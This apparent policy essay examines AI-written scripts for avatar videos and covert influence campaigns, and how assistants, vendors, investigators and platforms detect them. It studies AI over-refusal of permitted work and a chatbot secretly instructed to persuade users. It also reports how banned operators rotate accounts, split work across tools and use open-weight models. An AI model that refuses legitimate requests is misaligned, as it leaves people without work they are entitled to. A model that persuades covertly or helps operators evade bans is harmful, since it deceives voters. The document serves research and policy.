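
Identity checks establish who the customer is, but a verified customer can still hide whom it is working for. Comm&Sense, the French agency LKM and the Istanbul company selling an election platform were all businesses that might well have passed a check of company records.

A vendor can reduce the problem by asking agencies to name the client for each political video and by displaying that name unless there's a good reason not to. Some agencies will lie, but a named firm that lies leaves evidence with the vendor and can't open a new account as easily as an anonymous user can. Verification is therefore useful for deterrence and later investigation. A fake neighbour is still fake when the agency behind it is verified, so Synthesia's exemption of enterprise customers from its ban on misrepresenting affiliation looks like a mistake. An assistant should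 decline to write posts for twelve invented residents even if it knows that the agency asking is verified.

### Small groups and people in danger

The port company can probably afford an Enterprise plan, but the residents' association that opposes the terminal may not be able to. Synthesia's *Which avatar type is right for me?* page lists a Studio avatar made from the customer's own footage at $1,000 on top of a subscription. A rule against covert persuasion could therefore mean that only the richer side of a dispute can use avatars.

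For most local groups, this is a tolerable burden. Residents with real grievances can film themselves on a phone, giving the kind of testimony the hidden sponsor was trying to fake.

That answer does not help people who can't safely appear on camera. Under Synthesia's current rules, Connectas would need an Enterprise plan and a custom avatar to broadcast Venezuelan news. A designed face would keep viewers from identifying its reporters, but the organisation would still have to identify itself to the vendor, and a hostile government might try to obtain that record. The vendor can limit the danger by verifying the organisation without collecting its reporters' names. A group that has no legal existence, or that trusts no foreign company with its name, would still be unable to use the service.

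A text assistant has even less reason to copy this part of the model. An organisation that can't have an avatar can still publish an article, but a writer who had to show identification to get help with political text would lose something much more basic. The assistant can be strict about false claims without requiring names. "We are withholding our names for our safety" is honest, and a dissident can use it without telling the assistant anything more. "I'm Maya, and I've lived here all my life" is dishonest if nobody called Maya has ever lived there.

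### A line that the user can delete

Synthesia reviews the video itself and forbids customers from removing its watermarks. An assistant that only writes the script can't stop a user from deleting the sentence about the port company. Any machine-readable mark in the text is also lost when an avatar reads the script aloud, so the video vendor has to add a new mark to the video.

The disclosure line is still worth writing, mainly because most people who receive it don't want to delete it. A training manager in Rotterdam may not know that her realistic avatar has needed a label since August. If the assistant includes the disclosure in the first draft and mentions the rule in a sentence, she avoids a legal problem. A spoken disclosure also remains in the video when someone crops it or reposts it without the caption.

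If the user asks to remove the line, the assistant can put a caption in the production notes instead. If it sends the script directly to a video service, it can include the caption, and the service can check that the finished video contains it. For videos that pass through several parties, the European Commission suggests that deployers require the label in their contracts with distributors. The port company could do the same with its agency, and pay only if the line is still in the video when it is released.

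## The view that detection belongs to account investigators and platforms

On this view, an assistant should write almost any ordinary script, and investigators at AI companies and social media platforms should deal with the abuse. A sponsor who deletes the disclosure line still has to post the video, and a campaign usually needs more than one. The posts and repeated requests for scripts leave evidence that an assistant can't see while it writes a single script.

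One case shows the appeal of leaving detection to investigators and platforms. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI then found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a link to Rybar. An honest press office might have sent the same prompt, but it wouldn't have posted the tweets under six unrelated names.

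Investigators can also see facts about an account that don't appear in the conversation. A supposed Hong Kong consultancy called Nimbus Hub used ChatGPT to draft emails inviting American officials to paid consultations, and the drafts sometimes looked like ordinary recruitment. But the accounts connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and were mostly active during office hours in mainland China.

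Sometimes a sincere user doesn't know what a script is for. In the Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, local researchers worked in good faith for a front organisation, apparently without knowing that Russians ran it, as Antoniuk reports. If one of them had asked an assistant for a presenter script and explained its purpose, the explanation would have been honest but wrong. OpenAI, however, could see the Russian accounts that were writing reports about the organisation.

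An account's history also connects requests made in separate conversations, such as twelve orders for plain port scripts, or a refused request and the milder version the user tries the next day.

### OpenAI's decision of April 2025

OpenAI moved some way towards this view when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests new models for severe risks. It had previously assessed, before releasing a model, whether the model might manipulate people on a large scale. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop these assessments and rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models.

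OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the risks that the company tracks in this way to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement stayed on the list. The announcement doesn't explain which criteria persuasion fails, but the second and the last seem the likely ones. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release. And unlike a pathogen, which nobody can recall, a campaign for a port terminal takes weeks, during which somebody may notice it and take it down.

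Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected that persuasion may be especially dangerous to some people, such as children and those in authoritarian states. Both are good reasons to test how persuasive a model is before release. Such a test would do little about Maya, though, because it might show that her script changes minds but couldn't show whether she exists or who is paying for her.

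The decision also left more to the model than the news coverage suggested. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through investigations of misuse, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and the Model Spec, which governs what the assistant writes.

The decision still appears to stand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, promises changes to the framework, but it focuses on cyberattacks, monitoring and alignment and doesn't mention persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to a new model and still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

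### From a suspicious pattern to a ban

OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute, the self-described expert community in Israel, shows how investigators work. It began with social media posts that ChatGPT had written. The users prompted in Russian and connected through VPNs, since OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Neither fact proves deception, because many people use VPNs for privacy and many Russians live abroad.

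The same users' other requests provided further evidence. One had ordered logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of what the channels were doing. A freelance designer might well make the logos but would have little reason to want the summaries.

The investigators also looked for the generated text in public. They found posts promoting the institute on five platforms, some under its own name and others under the names of what looked like ordinary users. This comparison matters most because it can show concealment that the prompts only suggest. It also led them to the institute's website, whose articles ChatGPT had not written. Of 36 articles linked to the institute's experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one article, on migration, to an Australian professor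 of food science.

OpenAI banned the accounts. Anthropic follows a similar routine, and after a ban it uses what it learned to adjust its automated detection. It also often passes indicators, such as web domains and account names, to other companies so they can search their own systems.

A ban requires less knowledge than a public accusation. Anthropic banned the Kenyan user without learning the person's real identity, and it banned the French agency LKM without establishing who had commissioned its articles. Naming a culprit is riskier. According to Fortune (2026), the Burke Institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank, and OpenAI could not determine how the Russian users were connected to some real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. Fortune did find a listed author who hadn't known that the site was using her name. Reporters can check a claim like that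 but not the prompts, so a customer who disputes a ban depends on the company to review it.

### Where the leads come from

Anthropic's own detection systems found the election platform aimed at Malaysia and four accounts that supplied Russian state media. In another case, a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to the user behind the Central African radio station. Their reporting also independently confirmed who was involved and showed that Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017, which Claude could not have learned from a request for a job description.

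Anthropic's lead in the Kenyan case came from a competitor, OpenAI, which reported "recidivist activity" on its own platform. The phrase suggests that OpenAI had dealt with the user before. Anthropic then found the batches of tweets on Claude. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on the user whose articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. Meta also banned Facebook pages that carried the user's work while posing as African news outlets. One of them, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called "Farmtown5".

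Such tips are valuable because nobody sees a whole operation. Anthropic points out that it may see one while the operators are still building it, whereas a social media site usually sees it only once the content is circulating. After the operation goes live, Anthropic relies on public posts, news reports and data from other companies, which are sometimes not enough. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude, and OpenAI couldn't confirm how the Rybar user's tweets had reached the accounts that posted them.

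The table below applies this to the port case, in which a hidden sponsor orders videos of Maya and eleven more invented neighbours.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | One request and the conversation around it | Orders in other conversations, and the finished videos |
| The AI company's investigators | The account's full history, its connections and any linked accounts | What happens to the scripts after they leave the service |
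| The video vendor | The customer, the avatars and the finished videos | The client behind an agency, and the accounts that post the videos |
| The social media platform | Who runs the posting accounts, from where, and when they opened | The order for twelve neighbours |
| Journalists and outside researchers | Public posts, company records and what local people tell them | Prompts and private account data |

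A local reporter might solve this case fastest, by knocking on doors in the harbour district and asking for Maya.

### When the ban comes too late

By the time investigators act, the operator already has the script. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write news articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic dates all the disruptions in its September 2026 document to December 2025 or later, so it banned the former editor at least two months after the vote.

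Supporters of later investigation can reply that a script deceives nobody until someone publishes it. They can also argue that a long campaign needs a steady supply of new material, which a ban interrupts. The Kenyan user, for example, lost access to Claude well before the 2027 election.

Leaving detection to account investigators and platforms is reasonable for campaigns that run for months, but it is a weak approach when a single performance is enough. If the council votes on the port terminal on Thursday, banning the sponsor's account the following Monday won't change the result. The testimony that the Emirati operation prepared for the UN posed the same problem, because each witness needed to speak only once.

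### Users who come back

A banned user can open another account. OpenAI banned the accounts connected to Comm&Sense, the Philippine marketing company, and then saw signs that the operators had tried several times to return. It reported on Stop News, the Russian operation with the AI newsreader, in October 2024 and again the next year (OpenAI, 2025). In Bangladesh, a single operator who invented news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

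But an operator who opens a new account still has the same habits. The Bangladeshi operator's software requested batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic expects attempts to return and has built detection around the operation's behaviour, so it doesn't need to recognise a name or email address. The operator could change the numbers, but would have to keep changing them, which would make the work harder to automate.

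It isn't clear how often bans succeed, because the companies can report only the returning users they recognise. A banned user who comes back and takes more care to avoid detection may look like a new customer. Bans probably work best against businesses such as Comm&Sense, which need a repeatable process, and worst against someone who wants one script.

### Several models, or one on the operator's own machine

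Operators can also divide their work among different companies' tools. The Godsin user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini, Google's assistant, and had it alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. Neither company would have seen the whole job from its own records. Companies can address this by sharing indicators, which worked in the Kenyan case, but only if they choose to tell a competitor what they know.

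Open-weight models, which operators can download and run on their own machines, are harder to deal with because no company has an account to monitor. The user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi named two of them, DeepSeek and Qwen.

That operation still left traces elsewhere. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's social media accounts in the first few days. The user then revealed the campaign by bringing its status report to ChatGPT. Operators who could run a Chinese model privately don't always do so. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's remark that it was "ironic" for a Chinese campaign about American AI to use American AI, although OpenAI couldn't explain the choice.

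Open-weight models are a weak reason for stricter refusals, because neither a refusal by ChatGPT nor a ban affects a model running in somebody's office. If operators move to such models, more of the detection work falls to the platforms, which can still see the accounts that post the videos.

### What monitoring costs honest customers

Account investigation spares honest users some refusals and awkward questions, but a stranger may read their work. OpenAI identified some users in Cambodia as scam workers because they had given "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice. Few people will mind that discovery, but the same system can also find a port company's unannounced redundancies or the names of reporters whom a hostile government wants to arrest.

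Even an accurate detector would expose many innocent customers to investigation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 accounts order presenter scripts and 100 of them belong to covert operators. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send investigators 90 covert accounts and 999 honest ones, or about eleven honest accounts for each covert one. Most of the honest customers would never find out that investigators had opened their files, so the intrusion would annoy them less than a refusal but be harder to challenge.

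The company can reduce this intrusion by narrowing the search before a person reads anything. A second automated check could search public posts for the flagged text under several unrelated names, which should rule out most of the 999. If investigators start with published posts, for example after a tip from Meta or a journalist, they can search for the account that produced them without opening other customers' files. The company still has to keep conversations, or some record of them, long enough to make the comparison.

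OpenAI says it aims to detect threats "without disrupting the work of everyday users". That aim doesn't settle the privacy question, because someone could read an honest customer's conversations without disrupting their work. Customers also need to know who may read their conversations and how to contest a ban. Appeals matter to whole firms because Anthropic sometimes bans the organisation along with the account, so one employee's covert campaign could lock out honest colleagues.

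### What is left for the model

If investigators handle detection, the assistant can write the plain port script without trying to work out whether eleven more orders will follow or who employs the user. It can also lean towards helping in doubtful cases, because its answer is no longer the only protection.

An assistant should still decline when the user has described the deception, as the Kenyan user did. The fact that an investigator might catch the user later is a poor excuse for writing the tweets.

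Investigators also don't need the assistant to comply, because they learn mainly from what the user types. The Kenyan instructions would have been just as visible to Anthropic if Claude had declined. A refusal might send the user elsewhere and stop investigators from learning more, but the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi returned about two weeks after ChatGPT refused. A company can also treat the refusal as a lead and check what the account does next.

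The assistant is also still responsible for what it writes. Platforms can remove all twelve neighbours' accounts, but only after some people have heard Maya say that she has lived by the harbour all her life. Investigation also doesn't help the training manager in Rotterdam, who isn't running a covert campaign and only needs a reminder about the label.

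## What wrongful refusals cost and what a script adds to a campaign

Investigators may catch a covert sponsor later, but the assistant has to answer the request now. It could commit a wrongful refusal by declining a legitimate request or weakening the script, or it could give wrongful help to a covert campaign. Which risk it should accept depends on how often each mistake would happen and how much damage it would do.

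### One answer for everyone who sends the request

An assistant that can't tell two users apart has to give both the same answer, so each answer works like a policy for everyone who sends that request.

Refusing does more good than harm when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Here *p* is the probability that the request is covert, *A* is the harm that the script would add to a covert campaign, and *B* is what a legitimate user loses if the assistant refuses. If the sponsor would have posted much the same video without the assistant's help, *A* is close to zero, even if the campaign is very harmful.

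As an invented example, suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000, or 999 honest users for each hidden sponsor, and *B* is $20, perhaps half an hour of a training manager's time. Refusal then makes sense only if *A* exceeds 999 × $20, or $19,980. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise *p* to about 9% and lower the threshold to about $200. A ratio of 10 would lower the threshold only to about $2,000.

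### Rare disasters and second attempts

*A* is an average over all the covert users who might send the request, and a few of them could do far more damage than the rest. Suppose one in every 100 covert port scripts changes the result of a council vote and costs the town $10 million, while the other 99 do no harm. *A* is then $100,000, so the assistant should refuse everybody, even though only one request in 100,000 leads to that loss. If the vote cost the town $1 million instead, *A* would be $10,000 and the assistant should help everybody.

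Nobody can estimate the harm from a bad planning decision that precisely, let alone the chance that one script would cause it. People can imagine almost any persuasive text leading to disaster, so an assistant that gave full weight to imagined disasters would refuse to write most persuasive text. It's more sensible to look for a specific way the text could cause harm. When the Central African user asked Claude to name real people as militants, the answer could have led directly to harm, because security forces might have acted on the names. Hardly any honest users would have needed that answer.

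The formula also does not account for users rewording a refused request and trying again. If a refusal stops only one hidden sponsor in four, it prevents a quarter of the harm, and the threshold rises from $19,980 to $79,920. If honest users can also try again, and this cuts their average loss from $20 to $5, the threshold returns to $19,980.

A refusal is therefore worth less than the simple formula implies if honest users generally give up sooner than covert operators. Some covert operators, including the Istanbul company selling the election platform, kept trying, while an HR manager who wants one video by Friday may write the script herself.

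### Synthesia's removals and appeals

Synthesia publishes figures on its moderation decisions in an annual report, *Futuresafe*. *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026) summarises the 2025 edition. The appeal figures for 2024 come from *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that software checked | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
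| Items that software removed | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items that people reviewed | 792,586 | 441,086 |
| Items that people removed | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Appeals | Over 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | About 31% |

One figure is uncertain because the same summary elsewhere lists 382,792 manual reviews for 2025. The totals also cover every kind of violation, with no separate count for political or news scripts.

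Synthesia removed about 912,000 items in 2025. Customers appealed 12,450 of those removals, or roughly one in 73, and won about 31% of the appeals. Customers who expect to win are more likely to appeal, so that rate may not hold for all removals. The number of mistaken removals could be anywhere from about 3,900, if customers appealed every mistake, to about 283,000, if the 31% applied to all removals, and the appeals data aren't enough to narrow that range.

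Some of the customers who didn't appeal had presumably broken the rules and knew it. Others may have edited the script, given up or gone to a competitor. A successful appeal shows only that Synthesia misapplied its rules. If a rule is too strict, a removal can follow it correctly and still deprive an honest customer of a useful video. Appeals also don't measure wrongful help, since a hidden sponsor whose video is approved has no reason to complain. To estimate the error rate, Synthesia would need to have fresh reviewers check random samples of both removed and approved items.

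The 31% is not unusual. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged through internal appeal systems, though those appeals have the same selection problem.

The change since 2024 is harder to dismiss because successful appeals more than tripled, from roughly 1,200 to 3,900, while removals only doubled. More generous reviewers or better-argued appeals could explain this, but so could stricter software. In April 2026 Voica acknowledged that Synthesia had deliberately made its early safeguards strict, and that they had blocked some videos with legitimate intent and context. The company is now trying to reduce these false positives.

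Voica also said that customers can now edit a rejected video and resubmit it. Until recently, a customer whose video failed moderation could lose access to the whole project, including earlier versions that broke no rule. An honest training manager may now lose a few minutes to a wrongful refusal instead of an afternoon. A hidden sponsor can also edit and resubmit, and gets Synthesia's real-time warnings about scripts that might break its policies. The change is still a good one, but it lowers both *B* and the protective value of a refusal.

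### Refusals that ignore good reasons

Moderation figures can't show whether an assistant refuses for sensible reasons. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Blind Refusal* with a different kind of request, from users who wanted help getting round rules that didn't deserve obedience. One simulated user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Others faced rules that an employer had imposed retroactively or that an authority had no power to make.

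An AI model wrote the 1,290 cases. Automated checks removed any in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the method of evasion gave the assistant a separate reason to refuse. The team sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and another AI model classified the answers. A refusal could be a flat no or a reply that offered sympathy and general information but left the user unable to do what they had asked.

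The models refused 75.4% of the requests for help evading indefensible rules. Some of those requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still refused 59.6% of the ones that a separate check found did not. The models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of all the answers about indefensible rules, and in more than half of the refusals.

Models that helped more often weren't necessarily better at distinguishing bad rules from good ones. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests to evade bad rules, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade good ones. Across all the models, the rate for good rules was only 4.2%.

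These results don't measure how often models refuse to write presenter scripts. A company that wants a welcome video isn't asking to break a rule, and even the censored journalist's request differs from a request for a newsreader. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested. Human reviewers agreed closely with the AI judge on which answers were refusals, but less well on whether the model had engaged with the reasons, so the 57.5% figure is probably too high.

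The result still matters for *B* because it shows that refusals can follow the category of a request even when the model discusses the user's circumstances. If the same thing happens with scripts, a playwright could explain her harbour-town play in full and get a kind paragraph about misinformation instead of a script, a loss that a count of flat refusals would miss. The loss could be much more than $20 for people like the Venezuelan journalists behind El Pana and La Chama, who had few other safe ways to broadcast.

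### How far the published operations spread

The first evidence on *A* is how many people the known operations reached. Anthropic and OpenAI rate their cases on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories are based on how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and operations that prompt a policy response or a call to violence rank highest.

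| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| One: one community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets; Chinese posts about American AI |
| Two: several platforms, with little sign of a real audience | Comm&Sense in the Philippines; Stop News; the French agency LKM; the Malaysian election platform; the MEK network |
| Three: several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute (low end); Iranian state propaganda bodies; the Bangladeshi fake-news operator; the Emirati operation; Rybar (top end) |
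| Four: mainstream media | Radio Lengo Songo; the campaign for Konstantin Rudnev (low end); the "Dr Manuel Godsin" articles (low end) |

PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's rating of the posts about American AI. Anthropic did not rate the accounts that supplied Russian state media.

Posting a lot did little for some of these operations. Comm&Sense posted thousands of comments or more, but OpenAI found none with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. The Rudnev campaign also did badly on social media, and reached Category Four only because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles.

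Radio Lengo Songo had by far the widest reach of the Category Four cases. It broadcast the operation's material every day on 98.9 FM, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. More generally, Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the content. Claude helped fill the station's schedule, but because the station already had a transmitter, the Russian user could still have reached the same audience if Claude had refused every script, though with more staff or more time.

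The Rybar user's tweets come close to a natural experiment on this point, because six accounts posted text from the same prompt. The most successful tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison isn't perfect because the wording also varied, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

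OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) gives viewing figures for the operation closest to the port script. Views of the TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300. The YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, with no sign that anyone reshared them or the press cited them. OpenAI first put the operation in Category Three because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. It lowered the rating after other researchers found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their content to those sites.

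These ratings describe how far an operation spread, not how much it influenced people. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened without the operation. A video can reach a million people who already agreed with it without changing what they do. The ratings also cover the whole operation, so they don't isolate what the assistant added.

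A low rating can also hide serious harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the scale for working badly when an operation doesn't need a wide audience. The MEK network is in Category Two, but it used an AI copy of a real activist to talk to his contacts in Iran, and any contact it deceived could be in danger. Similarly, if seven councillors will decide the planning dispute over the terminal, a video that persuades two of them might matter more than one with 63,300 views.

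### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In one, elite competitive debaters moved people's views on British policy questions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

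In another experiment, the AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. That is a good reason to check a script's facts, but it doesn't make the script covert.

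A video script has few of these advantages. A minute of speech is about 150 words, half the length of one average AI reply. The port script's opening lines make three claims about the terminal, while the AI made about 37 in a typical conversation. Maya can't answer a viewer who is worried about noise. The viewer can also scroll away, whereas the participants had agreed to a chat that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The experiment didn't test scripts, but the result for the slowed-down AI suggests that an assistant may have little edge over a capable human writer when the text has to be short.

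The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

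The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the conversation's effect was about 21 percentage points. The campaign's was about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in the secret campaign never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more openings. Those who did see it usually got a brief aside, and people who got more of these mentions were no more persuaded. Some people also noticed the campaign, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

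Maya's video differs from both kinds of chat. It can discuss the terminal from the first second, without waiting for an opening, but it still has to find viewers. Ordinary campaign advertising may be a better comparison. Velez and colleagues judge the secret campaign's effect to be about as small as the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate. But an advertisement usually names its sponsor, whereas the hidden sponsor relies on a neighbour's credibility, and neither team measured how much that adds.

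A small persuasive effect is enough for a rough estimate of *A*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 people watch Maya and 1% change their minds. For *A* to reach $19,980, each of those 50 changes would have to cause about $400 of harm that the sponsor couldn't have caused with its own script. The video also misleads the other 4,950 viewers about who is speaking, and real residents may find it harder to convince anyone afterwards. But most of that harm would remain if the sponsor wrote the script itself.

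### What an assistant adds beyond one script

A sponsor who wants 150 friendly words about a port can write them in an afternoon. An assistant adds more when the job needs many texts, a language the operator doesn't know, or an answer within minutes. But honest customers value the same things, so a large *A* may come with a large *B*.

Translation is useful to both influence campaigns and legitimate businesses. One of the Stop News videos had a caption with a basic French mistake that didn't appear in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. The operators were apparently publishing in a language they couldn't proofread. In the Iranian case, Anthropic found work in six languages and plans for 20. The assistant gave these users a skill they seem to have lacked. But a company with staff in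 Dakar and Lyon needs French just as much, and either kind of user could turn to an ordinary translation tool. A request for translation is therefore a poor reason to refuse.

Speed matters most when there is a deadline. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and at least one piece of this material aired. The French agency's websites once published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The same speed would help a sponsor who learns on Tuesday that the council will vote on Thursday, or a port company that has to tell its staff about an accident.

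The **volume** of text matters less than whether it is for one speaker or made to look like the work of many people. The Bangladeshi operator, working alone, produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which would otherwise have taken a small newsroom, but Mondelēz has made 30,000 legitimate videos. Twelve scripts for the port company's presenter give its staff twelve lessons, while scripts for twelve invented neighbours let a hidden sponsor fake a crowd. An honest company needs scripts like that only for a rehearsal.

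Writing scripts for twelve neighbours by hand is tedious, because each neighbour needs their own voice and their own reason for supporting the terminal. An assistant removes most of that work, so it adds more to the sponsor's campaign by writing all twelve scripts than by writing one.

### Putting prices on the twenty residents

The formula compares only writing the text as asked with refusing to write it. For the user who wanted twenty residents, a third option was labelled character cards, including some for opponents of the terminal.

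At a 9% chance of covert use, there are about 100 hidden sponsors for every 999 honest users. Suppose a full set of residents lets each sponsor do $500 of additional harm. Suppose a refusal stops every sponsor but costs each honest user $20, while the character cards cost each honest user only $2 in extra editing but let each sponsor do a fifth of the harm. All these figures are invented.

| Answer | Loss to 999 honest users | Harm through 100 sponsors | Total |
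|---|---|---|---|
| Write the residents as asked | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Refuse | $19,980 | $0 | $19,980 |
| Write labelled character cards | $1,998 | $10,000 | $11,998 |

The cards are the best option here, but only because they prevent most of the harm. If a sponsor could still do more than about 36% of it, refusing would be better. Labels alone would probably not prevent enough, because a sponsor could delete all twenty in a few minutes. Replacing the residents who complain about noise and house prices with convincing supporters would take longer, although a sponsor could ask another assistant to do it.

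The same method gives a different result for one plain port script. At 1 in 1,000, even a script that added $500 of harm would fall far short of the $19,980 needed to justify a refusal. Having Maya introduce herself as the port company's presenter could still be worthwhile. If it prevented half of that $500, it would be justified as long as it cost the average honest user less than about 25 cents, or a few seconds of a training manager's time. A manager could read one extra sentence in that time, but disputing it with the assistant would take longer.

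## Whether the judgment can be trained

The request for the plain port script and the one for twenty residents share most of their words but call for different answers, so the model has to learn which differences matter. Developers know how to make a model refuse more or less often, but making it refuse the right requests is harder. Researchers have mostly tested their methods on political prompts, security questions and fictional dilemmas rather than on presenter scripts.

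### A proposed training procedure

The procedure proposed below combines methods from those experiments. It starts with written guidance that gives a reason for every rule. For example, a rule against scripts for invented residents would come with an explanation of why an invented resident misleads voters but not staff in a rehearsal. A model that has learned the reason is more likely to answer well when the speaker is an invented nurse or the viewers are a theatre audience.

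The developer then writes example requests, mostly in sets where the requests differ by a single fact. Each example should include everything the assistant would receive in real use, such as a system prompt and earlier messages. The decisive fact should appear in a different place each time, or the model may learn to rely on only the last message.

Next, the model drafts several replies to each request, and people or a stronger model improve the best ones. The wording of refusals in these replies can affect how often the trained model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small open models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. When the safety examples opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B later complied with only 39% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, compared with 71% when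 the examples gave only the reason. In a further comparison, reasons that named the specific act led to 80% compliance, against 66% for generic ones. After training on reasons alone, compliance rose only from 2% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and stayed at 2% on another. An example reply about fake neighbours should therefore skip the apology and say that voters would take these people for real residents.

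A grader, usually another AI model, scores the replies against the guidance. It should have exactly the information the assistant had. If it were also told which users were secretly sponsors, it would give the assistant lower scores for failing to guess. If half the users in the training set were sponsors, the assistant would then learn to be as suspicious as if half its real users were, when the true share may be closer to one in a thousand.

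The grader should check the model's reasons as well as its decision. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants that see through a user's camera, reports that models refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they had understood and 24.4% of those they had not. When a user wanted to record someone secretly, a Baichuan model refused, but it judged the request harmless when asked follow-up questions. Gemini recognised the harm but still suggested places to hide the camera. A grader that counted only refusals would have rewarded Baichuan even though it had misjudged the request.

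The last step changes the model itself. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers one request several times. Training then makes a reply more likely if its grade is above the average for that request, and less likely if it is below. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*advantage* = *grade* − *average grade*

Suppose a user asks for the plain staff script and a grader scores four replies, with grades invented for this example. A script for a company presenter gets 0.9, and the same script with a needless paragraph about disinformation gets 0.6. A script in which Maya claims to have lived by the harbour all her life gets 0.4, and a refusal gets 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the best reply has an advantage of 0.4 and the refusal has one of −0.4. The script with the needless paragraph also becomes slightly more likely at this stage, because its grade is above average.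 Once good replies are common and the average has reached, say, 0.8, training starts to make that script less likely. But if the grader finds no fault with the paragraph and gives both scripts 0.9, training won't remove it.

### Eight versions of the port script

The port request has eight versions because three facts in it can each take two values. The sponsor is disclosed if the user says the port company's name will be on screen, and hidden if the user says nothing in the video may mention the company. The speaker is either Maya or twenty residents with different biographies, and the audience is either new staff or people about to vote on the terminal. The replies in the table are also proposals.

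| Sponsor | Speakers | Audience | Desired reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | One | Staff | Write it, with Maya as the company's presenter |
| Hidden | One | Staff | Write it without the company's name |
| Disclosed | Twenty | Staff | Write labelled character cards, including opponents of the terminal |
| Hidden | Twenty | Staff | Write the same cards |
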